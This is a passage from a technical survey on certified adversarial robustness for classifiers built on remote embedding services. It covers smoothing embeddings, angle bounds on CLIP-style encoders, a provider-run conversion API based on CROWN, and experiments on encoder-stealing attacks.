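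A client with more than two labels can use a convex head first, to pick out the sensitive label, and then any other head to sort the remaining pictures. The mapping company could protect "stop" this way if it worried mainly about vandals trying to make stop signs disappear from the map. Pfrommer and colleagues tried the two-step design on computer files, using a convex network to separate malware from clean files and an ordinary network to identify 24 types of malware. The overall accuracy was 96.5%.

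### Choosing a head

| Head and method | Tightness | Local work per picture | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or cosine | exact | one division per rival | certain |
| Hidden layers, Lipschitz product | often loose | one division per rival | certain |
| Hidden layers, verifier | very loose to nearly exact | seconds to many minutes | certain |
| Smoothed | best possible from vote shares alone | N runs of the head | holds for the vote, with confidence 1 − α |
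| Convex | not exact in general | one forward and one backward pass | certain, but for one label only |

A linear head is the sensible first choice. If the encoder already separates the classes well, hidden layers add little accuracy and replace an exact radius with one that is looser or slower to compute. If a linear head is not accurate enough, smoothing a head with hidden layers is the most practical alternative for a client that can accept a small probability of error.

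### Why a feature radius is not yet a certificate

The attacker changes the picture, but R_F measures distances between embeddings, so R_F alone doesn't show how hard an attack is. Suppose the provider multiplied every embedding by 1,000 and the client divided its head's weights by 1,000. Every picture would keep its scores and label, and attacks would be just as easy, but a feature radius of 0.6 would become 600.

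The two encoders from the earlier two-neuron example show the same problem with the same head. Both return the same embedding, so the feature radius is 0.555 for both, but with the more sensitive encoder, the label can change when the picture moves by a tenth of that distance. If nothing limits the encoder's sensitivity, an arbitrarily small change to the picture could move the embedding by any distance, so even a large R_F would not guarantee a positive input radius.

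A ball of embeddings can also contain few embeddings of real inputs. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied classifiers trained on fixed sentence embeddings, for tasks such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Small balls around known sentences were easier to verify but contained few or no embeddings of other sentences, while larger balls covered more sentences but were harder to verify. The encoder may also place a sentence in a verified ball where it doesn't belong, and the head is then proved to give that sentence the wrong label.

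To turn R_F into an input radius, the client can smooth the encoder through further queries or ask the provider for help.

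## Smoothing the embeddings instead of the labels

A client can limit the encoder's effect on a small change without the provider's help. It sends noisy copies of a picture to the encoder, as in ordinary smoothing, but averages the returned embeddings instead of counting labels. This gives the smoothed encoder,

f̂(x) = average of f(x + ε) over the noise ε,

and the client applies its head to f̂(x). However abruptly f changes, f̂ changes slowly, at a rate the client can calculate from σ alone.

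The calculation only requires a limit on the length of the embeddings. The client can ensure this by scaling each vector it receives to length 1, and from here on f(x) means the scaled vector. The average embedding of the noisy copies has length less than 1 unless all the copies have the same embedding.

### How far the average can move

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, derive the rate by moving the picture in a direction v of length 1. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and differentiating the Gaussian density shows that the average embedding changes at the rate

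average of f(x + ε) · (ε · v) / σ².

Since f(x + ε) has length 1, the length of this vector is at most the average of |ε · v| / σ². The number ε · v is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and its average size is σ√(2/π). The Lipschitz constant of f̂ is therefore at most

√(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.80 / σ.

Neither the number of pixels nor the length of the embedding vector appears in the result. At σ = 0.5 the constant is about 1.60, so a feature radius of 0.6, measured at f̂(x), gives an input radius of 0.6 / 1.60 ≈ 0.376.

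More noise lowers the constant, but it also scatters the noisy embeddings, which shortens their average and usually shrinks the feature radius.

A straight-line bound is slightly wasteful for larger moves. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, prove that a change of length r moves the average by at most 2(2Φ(r / 2σ) − 1). An encoder whose output flips from −1 to 1 at a threshold reaches this limit exactly, so no smaller bound holds for every encoder. Setting the limit equal to the feature radius gives

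R = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + R_F / 4).

Both bounds allow the embedding to move in any direction, but a linear head responds only to movement towards a boundary. For a cosine head, each noisy embedding has a signed distance, between −1 and 1, to the boundary with a given rival. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) bounds how fast the average of any score with a fixed range can fall. The worst case is the same flat boundary as for votes, with the highest score on one side and the lowest on the other. Applied to the signed distance, the bound gives R = σΦ⁻¹((1 + R_F) / 2).

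The three formulas give these input radii at σ = 0.5:

| Feature radius at f̂(x) | Lipschitz constant | Exact movement bound | Signed distance (cosine heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| 0.6 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.421 |
| 0.9 | 0.564 | 0.598 | 0.822 |

A cosine head's feature radius can't exceed 1, so the movement bound never certifies more than 0.674 at this noise level. The signed distance has no such limit, so clients should use it for cosine heads and reserve the movement bound for heads with hidden layers.

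### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

Pautov and colleagues developed their bound for few-shot learning, in which a client has only a handful of labelled pictures per class. Each class's prototype is the average embedding of its pictures, and the head chooses the prototype closest to f̂(x). If c₁ is the closest prototype and c₂ belongs to a rival, the distance to the boundary between them is

(‖c₂ − f̂(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − f̂(x)‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

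The theorem as printed squares the length in the denominator, but the derivation in the paper's appendix gives the formula above. A client that used the printed version would get radii that are too large whenever two prototypes are less than 1 apart. The client should also compute the distance to the boundary with every rival prototype, not just the second-closest one as in the paper's procedure, because another boundary may be nearer.

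The client can only estimate f̂(x) by averaging over a sample of noisy copies. Pautov and colleagues therefore start with 1,000 copies and add more, up to 500,000, until confidence intervals separate the closest prototype from the rest. They tested 500 pictures from each of three datasets, using a small encoder and mostly σ = 1. Most pictures needed fewer than 10,000 copies, and the procedure abstained on between 1.2% and 3.8% of pictures.

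Wu and colleagues bound the sampling error of the whole vector at once. With N copies and an embedding of k numbers, the sample average lies within

√(8 ln((k + 1) / α) / 3N)

of f̂(x), except with probability α. For 1,024 numbers and α = 0.001, this distance is 0.061 at N = 10,000 and 0.019 at N = 100,000. The client subtracts it from the feature radius before using any of the formulas. At N = 10,000, the 0.421 in the table becomes 0.369.

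The application is image retrieval, where the system gives a picture the label of its nearest neighbour in a reference collection. Let m be the distance from the picture's embedding to the nearest reference with a different label minus the distance to the nearest reference with the same label. The label can't change until the embedding has moved by at least m / 2, because moving it by d changes each of these distances by at most d, and so reduces m by at most 2d.

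Wu and colleagues smooth the references as well as the query, so both have sampling error. In one of their tests, 14% of the pictures failed to get a certificate at N = 10,000 only because of that error, and about 4% failed at N = 100,000. The mapping company could avoid part of this loss by leaving its 5,000 reference photographs unsmoothed, since the attacker can't alter them. That would also save 500 million queries at N = 100,000, or $50,000 at the price assumed earlier.

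### A ball instead of an average

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the average with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. This method works for unbounded outputs, and for outputs that have no average, such as sets, as long as there is a distance between them.

To bound how far the centre can move when the picture changes by up to r = 0.25 at σ = 0.5, the client looks for a radius B such that a ball of that radius around the current centre contains more than Φ(r / σ), or 69.1%, of the noisy outputs. By the smoothing theorem, this ball still contains more than half of the outputs after any such change. The new centre is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the changed picture's outputs, so the two balls overlap. The smallest ball has radius at most B, so its centre is at most 2B from the old one.

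Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the limit to 3B, or to 10B for distances based on squared differences. By default they use 10,000 samples to find the centre and a million to certify it.

The method suits embeddings poorly because B measures how far individual noisy embeddings lie from the centre. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, they can all lie far from the centre while their average hardly moves. At r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the average of unit vectors moves by at most 0.395. To match that, 3B would have to be below 0.395, so about 70% of the noisy embeddings would have to lie within 0.13 of the centre. This requires a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the encoders in the next experiments are far less steady than that. The client can also scale its embeddings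 to length 1, so it gains little from a method that handles unbounded outputs.

### Bounding the angle

Xia and colleagues use the average differently in Feature-Space Smoothing. They take the clean embedding z = f(x) as a fixed reference and bound how far f̂ can turn away from it when the picture changes. They add the noise to the raw picture, so their radius is an input radius. In audio research, *feature-space smoothing* means adding noise to the features themselves, and *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) warns that the resulting radius certifies a different object.

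They summarise the encoder's stability at x in a Gaussian robustness score:

Ŝ(x) = ½ · (1 + average of cos(f(x + ε), f(x))).

It equals 1 if noise never changes the embedding, and 0.5 if noisy embeddings are on average at right angles to the clean one. The client calculates it from the N noisy embeddings and one clean embedding.

Let s(x′) be the average of ½(1 + f(x′ + ε) · z) over the noise, so that s(x) = Ŝ(x). The proof of the bound has three steps:

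1. Each term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so s(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − r / σ) whenever ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ r.
2. Dot products average like ordinary numbers, so f̂(x′) · z = 2s(x′) − 1.
3. The vector f̂(x′) is no longer than 1, so cos(f̂(x′), z) ≥ f̂(x′) · z as long as the right-hand side is positive.

Together these give

cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − r / σ) − 1.

Step 1 works because, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note, smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function, and a vote share is one such average.

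A cosine head keeps its label while the cosine stays above the threshold γ from the previous section. Xia and colleagues set the bound equal to γ and solve for r, which gives the radius for retrieving the best-matching text:

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ) / 2)).

The encoder determines Ŝ and the head determines γ. In the earlier example, the boundary was 0.3 away and γ was 0.954. Suppose that at σ = 0.5, the noisy embeddings have an average cosine of 0.98 with the clean embedding. Then Ŝ is 0.99 and Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is 2.33. The threshold gives Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 1.99, so the radius is 0.5 × (2.33 − 1.99) = 0.17. If the average cosine were 0.95, which is below γ, there would be no certificate.

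For the same picture, the signed distance gives a radius of 0.19 if the average embedding points in the same direction as the clean one. The angle bound gives a larger radius than the signed distance when the margin is wide, for example 0.87 instead of 0.78 when the clean embedding is 0.9 from the boundary. The client can compute both radii from the same queries and use the larger, because both certify the label that the head assigns to f̂(x).

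### CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP

Xia and colleagues tested three encoders pretrained on captioned pictures, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They froze each encoder and added a "booster", made up of a denoiser before the encoder and a small network, the mapper, after it. They trained the booster on 5,000 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes and evaluated it on 2,500 other pictures from the same classes, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

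Their first test involves no head. It measures the radius within which the cosine with the clean embedding provably stays above 0.5. The averages at σ = 0.5 were:

| Encoder | Without booster | With booster |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Ordinary pretrained encoders are evidently unstable under this much noise. The boosted figure for CLIP corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.89 between noisy and clean embeddings. The certificates also seem loose. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, they covered 0.8% of pictures for CLIP and 2.3% for SigLIP 2. But even at a radius of 2, the stronger of two attacks with full access to the weights pushed the cosine below 0.5 for only 2% of pictures for CLIP and 3% for SigLIP 2.

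The second test compares Feature-Space Smoothing with ordinary voting on the 50 ImageNet classes. Both methods use the booster and σ = 0.5.

| Encoder | Certified accuracy at 0.5, averaging | Certified accuracy at 0.5, voting | ACR, averaging | ACR, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.6% | 73.3% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | 81.3% | 80.9% | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | 71.3% | 71.0% | 0.91 | 0.83 |

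Averaging works about as well as voting here, but the stability of the embeddings can't explain these radii. Since γ is never negative, the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(Ŝ), which at σ = 0.5 is 0.34 more than the radius in the first test. That would limit the ACR to 0.79 for CLIP and 0.85 for SigLIP 2, below the reported 0.82 and 1.14. The head probably explains the difference, because it passes the embedding through a trained layer before comparing the result with the class prototypes. If the score measures the stability of that layer's output, it can be much higher than the embedding's score, but it is then specific to that head.

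Retrieval on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, tests the embeddings directly, because the system compares them with caption embeddings and has no trained head. The results are much weaker. The highest ACR for finding a correct caption was 0.100 for CLIP and 0.141 for SigLIP 2, both at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, these fell to 0.035 and 0.103. SigLIP 2 found a correct caption for 67.7% of clean photographs, but its best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 29.2%. Accepting a correct caption anywhere in the top five raised SigLIP 2's best ACR only to 0.155.

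Xia and colleagues attribute this to the captions. Many describe similar scenes, so the closest wrong caption often scores almost as well as the right one. If the scores differ by 0.02 and the two captions have a similarity of 0.9, γ is 0.999. The angle bound could then certify an image only if noise left its embedding almost unchanged. Results for traffic signs would probably fall between those of the two tests, because a client can train well-separated prototypes for ten sign types, but a "30" and an "80" may still have similar embeddings.

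### Which parts of the booster a client can train

A remote client can average embeddings and calculate scores, but it can't train the whole booster. Xia and colleagues measured the contribution of each part to the ImageNet results for CLIP at σ = 0.5:

| Parts used | ACR | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | Training through queries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.34 | 6.6% | none needed |
| mapper | 0.62 | 29.8% | yes |
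| denoiser | 0.73 | 46.7% | only in part |
| both | 0.82 | 50.0% | only in part |

The mapper takes a noisy embedding and adds a correction that should bring it closer to the clean one. Its main training loss is 1 minus the cosine between the corrected and clean embeddings. Two further terms keep the mapper's output statistically similar to clean embeddings and discourage corrections when there is no noise. All three terms use only embeddings that the encoder has already returned, without labels. With the eight noisy copies per picture that Xia and colleagues use in training, plus the clean original, the mapping company would send 45,000 queries for its 5,000 photographs, which would cost $4.50. It could store the embeddings and train on them as often as it liked.

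A client should make two changes to the published design. The first is to replace the mapper's attention and convolution blocks, which suit encoders that return many vectors per picture, with a plain network, which is enough for a service that returns one. The second is to rescale each vector to length 1 again after adding the correction and before averaging, because the proof needs unit vectors and the published formula omits this step.

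The denoiser has about 10 million parameters, and its loss combines the error in the image with the change in the embedding. A remote client can directly reduce only the image error, because reducing the embedding change requires gradients through the encoder, as does the stability objective for denoisers. Xia and colleagues did not test any substitute that such a client could use, such as a diffusion model. The 0.62 with the mapper alone is therefore the best figure in the table that a remote client could aim to reproduce in full.

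### From the estimated score to a certificate

The bound holds for the true score, but the client has only an estimate from N copies. A certificate therefore needs a lower confidence bound on the score, just as voting needs one on the vote share. Xia and colleagues calculate their radii from the estimate and describe no correction for sampling error, although they apply one to the voting baseline. Their radii are therefore estimates with no stated error probability, and the comparison with voting slightly favours averaging.

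The correction can matter a great deal when γ is high. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, subtracts 0.019 from the score at N = 10,000 and α = 0.001. In the worked example, this lowers Ŝ from 0.99 to 0.971, below the required 0.977, and eliminates the radius of 0.17. A client can get a smaller correction from an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured spread. If the standard deviation of the cosines is 0.01, the score is at least 0.988 and the radius is 0.13. For a score of 0.94, typical of boosted CLIP in the first test, even the Hoeffding correction reduces the radius by only about 0.07.

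In experiments with LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, Xia and colleagues average only eight copies, which takes 0.89 seconds per picture, compared with 4.04 for 64 copies. But eight copies are too few to support a certificate. Even if all eight had a perfect score of 1, the client could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that Ŝ is at least 0.001^(1/8), or 0.42, and every certificate needs more than 0.5. Measuring the score beforehand with 10,000 copies doesn't help either, because the theorem limits how far the exact average can turn, and an average of eight copies can still land on the other side of a boundary by chance.

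The LLaVA results are still encouraging as empirical evidence. Under one strong attack, smoothing with the booster raised accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 3.8% to 87.2%. The attacker could change every colour value by 16 brightness steps, which on the mapping company's photographs would be an ℓ2 distance of up to 24. Every radius in the certification tests is far smaller, so this result doesn't test the certificates, and a stronger attack might bring accuracy back down.

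### When averages beat votes

For a single head that the client has already trained, voting is usually the better choice because the average doesn't show how the noisy embeddings are spread. Suppose all 10,000 cosines in the worked example are at least 0.97. Since γ is 0.954, every noisy embedding is on the right side of the boundary, so the vote is unanimous and certifies a radius of 1.60. The angle bound gives 0.17 for the same copies, even before any correction.

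Kumar and colleagues recover part of the difference by recording what share of the copies exceeds each of several score levels. Each share can fall no faster than a vote share, and summing over the levels gives a lower bound on the average. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, this method gave significantly larger radii than the average alone. With one level, fixed in advance at a cosine of 0.97, the radius in the example rises to 0.40 with sampling error included, which is still only a quarter of the radius that voting certifies.

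Averaging embeddings has an advantage when several heads use the same picture, because the client can reuse one set of queries for all of them. If the client stores the clean embedding and a lower bound on its score, any cosine head then needs only its own γ. Storing the average embedding and its error bound works for other heads too. The mapping company could use the same photographs to classify signs, detect damage and match pictures to text, and could add heads later without sending another query.

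A client could also store all the noisy embeddings and count votes for each new head, but 10,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers take up about 41 megabytes per picture, compared with four kilobytes for the average. Each vote would also have its own error probability, while one bound on the score or the average covers every head. The difference is greatest when the client designs a head after looking at the stored embeddings. The client may then have fitted the head to the particular noise it drew, so the votes are no longer a fair sample for that head. A bound on the encoder's output remains valid however the client chooses the head.

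This property is useful for matching pictures against a growing collection. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses voting to protect perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that platforms use to recognise copies of known pictures. Its certificate covers the match decision for one query and one reference, so every new reference needs another vote count. A certified average also covers references added later, although the COCO results suggest its radius will be small when the collection contains many near-duplicates.

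## Converting a feature radius into an input radius with the provider's help

Smoothing takes thousands of queries because the client knows nothing about the encoder's weights. The provider knows the weights and could use them on the client's behalf without revealing them. Qu and colleagues call this design Robust Encoder as a Service. The provider runs a conversion API (F2IPerturb-API in their paper) alongside the ordinary service that returns embeddings.

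For each picture x, the client does the following.

1. It sends x to the ordinary service and receives the embedding f(x).
2. It computes the feature radius R_F of its head at f(x), by any method that suits the head.
3. It sends x and R_F to the conversion API and receives the input radius R.

### The composition lemma

A short lemma connects the two radii. Suppose that

1. the head gives the label g(f(x)) to every embedding less than R_F away from f(x), and
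2. ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ < R_F for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

Then g(f(x + δ)) = g(f(x)) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

To prove this, take any δ shorter than R. By the second condition, the embedding f(x + δ) lies less than R_F away from f(x). By the first condition, the head gives that embedding the same label as f(x).

The lemma is useful because the client and the provider can each check one condition alone. The client checks the first using only its head and one embedding. The provider checks the second using the encoder, the picture and the number R_F, without seeing the head or the client's labels.

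The head can also be smoothed by adding noise to the embedding. The first condition then holds with confidence 1 − α, and so does the final certificate, because the provider's calculation involves no sampling. Both conditions must refer to the same f, so a client that scales each embedding to length 1 before using it must convert R_F to the provider's original scale before sending it.

If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, the second condition holds for R = R_F / L, which is the division rule for a published constant. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves the lemma in this form. It requires the bound L only for distances measured from x, not for every pair of pictures.

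### What the provider computes

The provider wants the largest R that satisfies the second condition:

The input radius R at an input x is the largest r for which every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r changes the feature vector f(x) by less than the feature radius R_F, so that ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ < R_F.

Finding that maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Qu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound B(r). They compute B(r) with CROWN, which bounds a network's outputs by linear functions of its input.

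Let the embedding have k numbers. For each number fᵢ, CROWN produces two linear functions of the picture, one that stays below fᵢ throughout the ball of radius r and one that stays above it. The extremes of a linear function over a ball have a simple formula, so the provider can quickly work out the largest possible fall Lᵢ (a negative number or zero) and the largest possible rise Uᵢ. The i-th number can't change by more than the larger of the two in size, and combining all k limits gives

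B(r) = √(Σ max(Lᵢ², Uᵢ²)).

If B(r) is below R_F, no perturbation shorter than r can move the embedding by R_F or more, and r passes the test.

A binary search then looks for the largest r that passes, starting with a lower end of 0 and an upper end of 10. Each round tests the midpoint, which becomes the new lower end if it passes and the new upper end if it fails. The search stops when the ends are at most 0.001 apart, which takes 14 rounds, and returns the lower end.

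The answer is sound because the lower end is either zero or a radius that passed the test. A radius can fail because B(r) exceeds R_F even though the encoder's true maximum doesn't, but such a failure can only make the answer too small. Stopping at 0.001 also lowers the answer slightly, but Qu and colleagues found that an arbitrarily fine search would change the average certified radius (ACR) by less than 0.001.

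### One search, round by round

The two-neuron encoder from the discussion of bound propagation maps the picture (0.6, 0.8) to the embedding (1, 0), where the client's head has a feature radius of 0.5547. A perturbation of length r changes each neuron's sum by at most r, and the ReLU doesn't enlarge the change, so each of the two numbers in the embedding also changes by at most r. This gives B(r) = √(r² + r²) = 1.414r.

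| Round | r tested | B(r) | Below 0.5547? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.071 | no | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.536 | no | 0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.768 | no | 0 to 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.884 | no | 0 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 0.442 | yes | 0.3125 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.4688 | 0.663 | no | 0.3125 to 0.4688 |
| 7 | 0.3906 | 0.552 | yes | 0.3906 to 0.4688 |
| … | | | | |
| 13 | 0.3918 | 0.5542 | yes | 0.3918 to 0.3931 |
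| 14 | 0.3925 | 0.5550 | no | 0.3918 to 0.3925 |

The client receives R = 0.3918. Without the provider's help, it could not distinguish this encoder from one that returns the same embedding but is ten times as sensitive to input changes. For that encoder, B(r) is 14.14r, and the same request returns a radius of about 0.039.

The exact input radius for the first encoder is 0.555. B(r) allows both numbers to reach their limits at once, which no single perturbation can cause. A Lipschitz constant gives the client a larger radius in this case, because the encoder's constant is 1 and dividing the feature radius by it gives the full 0.555. In a deep network, however, the product of the layers' constants is often looser than B(r). Both methods give sound radii, so a provider can compute both and return the larger.

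### Two queries, but not two queries' worth of computation

Qu and colleagues tested the design on 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Their encoder has about 550,000 parameters, with four convolutional layers and one dense layer that returns 256 numbers. They compared the design with plain smoothing through the ordinary service, using 100,000 noisy copies per picture.

Converting the radius takes two queries per test photograph, one to each service. For 1,000 photographs, the mapping company would send 2,000 queries instead of about 100 million.

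The provider's help reduces server computation much less than it reduces the number of queries. On CIFAR10, the server spent 1.05 seconds per test picture, compared with 73.77 for plain smoothing. At the plain smoothing rate, an ordinary query takes less than a thousandth of a second, so one conversion uses as much server time as about 1,400 ordinary queries. If the provider charged for computation at the price assumed earlier, $0.10 per thousand queries, a conversion would cost about $0.14. Plain smoothing would cost $10 with 100,000 copies, but only $0.10 with 1,000.

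The gap may narrow further for a client who needs only a fixed radius. Voting with early stopping can prove a radius of 0.25 for an easy photograph with a few dozen copies. A conversion API could also save time on such requests by testing the required radius once instead of searching for the largest. If all rounds take equally long, one test would use about as much server time as 100 ordinary queries.

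As encoders get larger, conversion time grows faster than the time for an ordinary embedding. Qu and colleagues report that each round of the search takes time proportional to T²M³, where T is the number of layers and M is the number of neurons in the widest layer. Doubling the width of every layer therefore makes a round take eight times as long, while an ordinary embedding takes only four times as long if the layers are dense. The time of one second for an encoder with half a million parameters therefore doesn't indicate how long conversion would take for a commercial encoder.

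A client with several heads needs a separate conversion for each, because R_F depends on the head. The provider could avoid this repetition by returning B(r) for a list of radii. For any current or future head, the client would then look up the largest listed radius with B(r) below R_F.

### The radii depend on how the provider trains the encoder

On CIFAR10, Qu and colleagues report an ACR of 0.171 with conversion and 0.157 with plain smoothing, each at the best of five noise levels. On this evidence, conversion gives the client slightly larger radii on average, using a tiny fraction of the queries that plain smoothing uses.

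But the two figures come from different encoders. For plain smoothing, Qu and colleagues used an encoder trained with MoCo, a standard method that learns from unlabelled pictures by giving two altered versions of the same picture similar embeddings. For conversion, they trained the encoder with their penalty for magnifying small changes. The result looks very different when they use conversion with the ordinary MoCo encoder. The table gives the ACR for smoothed heads.

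| Encoder's training pictures | Client's task | Ordinary encoder, plain smoothing | Ordinary encoder, conversion | Encoder trained for certification, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR10 | 0.157 | 0.020 | 0.171 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | house numbers | 0.226 | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | STL10 | 0.134 | 0.015 | 0.143 |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 0.155 | 0.014 | 0.173 |
| STL10 | house numbers | 0.244 | 0.007 | 0.278 |
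| STL10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

With an ordinary encoder, conversion does worse than plain smoothing on every task, by a factor of 5 to 35. On CIFAR10, plain smoothing with only 100 noisy copies gave an ACR of 0.091, compared with 0.020 from conversion. A provider that added a conversion API would probably offer its clients very little unless it also trained the encoder for conversion.

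Qu and colleagues do not report results for plain smoothing on the encoder trained for certification. An encoder that magnifies changes less might also give steadier votes under noise, so the lead of 0.171 over 0.157 may come from the encoder alone. Conversion saves queries, but it might even reduce the radius.

Qu and colleagues found that conversion's advantage in certified accuracy was much larger at small radii than at large ones. An ACR of 0.171 is small. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image, changes each value by about 0.8 of a brightness step.

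Plain smoothing was also weaker in these tests than it is for a client today. Qu and colleagues mention putting a denoiser in front of the encoder, but object that a client with little data would struggle to train one. A client can now download a diffusion model to do the denoising. No published work compares the conversion API with diffusion denoising, though a comparison would help a client choose between them.

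Unlike any form of input smoothing, conversion can give a certificate with no probability of error if the client certifies an unsmoothed head with CROWN. With the encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet, this gave an ACR of 0.258 for house numbers, compared with 0.226 for plain smoothing. For CIFAR10 and STL10, the ACR was lower than with plain smoothing.

### Resized pictures

If a client's pictures are a different size from the encoder's input, the provider resizes them first. Standard bilinear resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, so it is a linear operation. Qu and colleagues treat resizing as an extra first layer of the encoder, so the returned radius applies to the picture at its original size.

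The test used CIFAR10 pictures scaled to three sizes, with smoothed heads at one fixed noise level. The average certified radius (ACR) was 0.068 for pictures 16 pixels wide, 0.153 for 32 and 0.305 for 64. A picture twice as wide and twice as tall has four times as many values, so the same small change to every value has twice the ℓ2 length. The doubling from 32 to 64 therefore reflects the larger picture rather than greater robustness. At both sizes, the average radius covers an even change of about 0.7 of a brightness step per value, so a client should not choose an upload size by comparing ℓ2 radii.

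### Word substitutions

The lemma works for any perturbation that the provider can bound, and Qu and colleagues adapt it to text. The attacker replaces words with synonyms, and the input radius is the number of words the attacker may replace without changing the label. The client still computes R_F for its head as before. The provider uses an extension of CROWN to bound each number in the embedding over all permitted substitutions, then searches over whole numbers of words.

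For the experiment, Qu and colleagues trained an LSTM encoder, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, on SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained a linear head on IMDB film reviews. The ACR was 2.517 words, with one query per training text and two per test text. The search starts with an upper bound of 10 words and stops when the bounds are one word apart, so it can return at most nine words.

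The experiment shows that the method also works on text, but it doesn't compare the method with smoothing or any other method on the same reviews. The certificates cover only substitutions from fixed lists of synonyms, so they give no protection against an attacker who inserts or deletes a word or rephrases a sentence.

### Stealing the encoder through the conversion API

A provider may worry that the radii reveal something about its weights. Liu and colleagues had already shown how to copy an encoder from its embeddings. Their attack trains a second encoder to reproduce the first one's embeddings on a modest set of images. It also trains the second encoder on flipped and recoloured versions of each image, using the unaltered image's embedding as the target, so these versions need no further queries.

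Qu and colleagues extended the attack to exploit the radii. For each of 10,000 images, the attacker picks a random feature radius between 0.01 and 0.5 and sends it to the conversion API. The attacker then adds a random perturbation to the image, with length equal to the returned input radius. If this moves the stolen encoder's embedding by more than the chosen feature radius, the attacker applies a penalty weighted by γ. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR10 classifier built on the stolen encoder.

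| Weight γ | 0 (original attack) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.3% | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.5% | 59.4% |

The radii raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, although the extended attack sent twice as many queries as the original. With a heavy penalty, the extended attack did worse than the original.

This is reassuring about only one attack. A random perturbation rarely moves an embedding nearly as far as the worst perturbation of the same length, so the penalty uses little of the information in each radius. An attacker could instead submit many feature radii for the same picture and trace out the whole curve B(r), which depends directly on the weights. Qu and colleagues also argue that an attacker could obtain a certified radius from the ordinary service by sending enough queries. That is true of a smoothing radius but not of B(r), because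 CROWN calculates B(r) inside the network and embeddings alone don't determine it.

Stealing attacks have also since improved. *Can't Steal? Cont-Steal!* (2023) reports better results with contrastive training, and *BESA* (2025) targets encoders whose providers alter the embeddings as a defence.

Such defences can invalidate certificates if the provider doesn't account for them. Liu and colleagues tested one that rounds every number in the embedding. With 256 numbers rounded to two decimal places, rounding can increase the distance between two embeddings by up to 0.16. The conversion API would have to subtract 0.16 from R_F before searching, and many pictures would lose their certificates. Liu and colleagues found that rounding did not make the stolen encoders any less useful, so the provider would lose those certificates without any benefit.

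### What has happened since 2023

No provider appears to have offered a conversion API. Two likely reasons are the growth in computing time and the poor results with ordinary encoders. Because of those results, a provider would have to train a new encoder before it had any customers for the service. Demand may also be weak. Cullen and colleagues point out that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, so few clients are in a position to ask for a conversion API.

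The API has had little visible influence on research either. *DPAdapter* (2024) cites the paper but is about training networks to tolerate the noise added to protect the privacy of training data. Work on certifying frozen encoders has used other methods, such as the smoothed embeddings of Xia and colleagues, which need no help from the provider.

The composition lemma has seen more later use than the service. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, without citing Qu and colleagues. They fine-tune a robust version of CLIP so that the embeddings of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Their head assigns the label whose cloud best fits the embedding, and its feature radius has a simple formula. They convert that radius into an input radius using the encoder's local Lipschitz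 constant, and report certified accuracy of 78.2% on CIFAR10 at radius 0.5 and 45.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.

These figures are not proven, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, which can give too low a value and so too large a radius. The method also saves little time. It takes 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image, while randomized smoothing, which does give a guarantee, takes 3.0 minutes in the same comparison.

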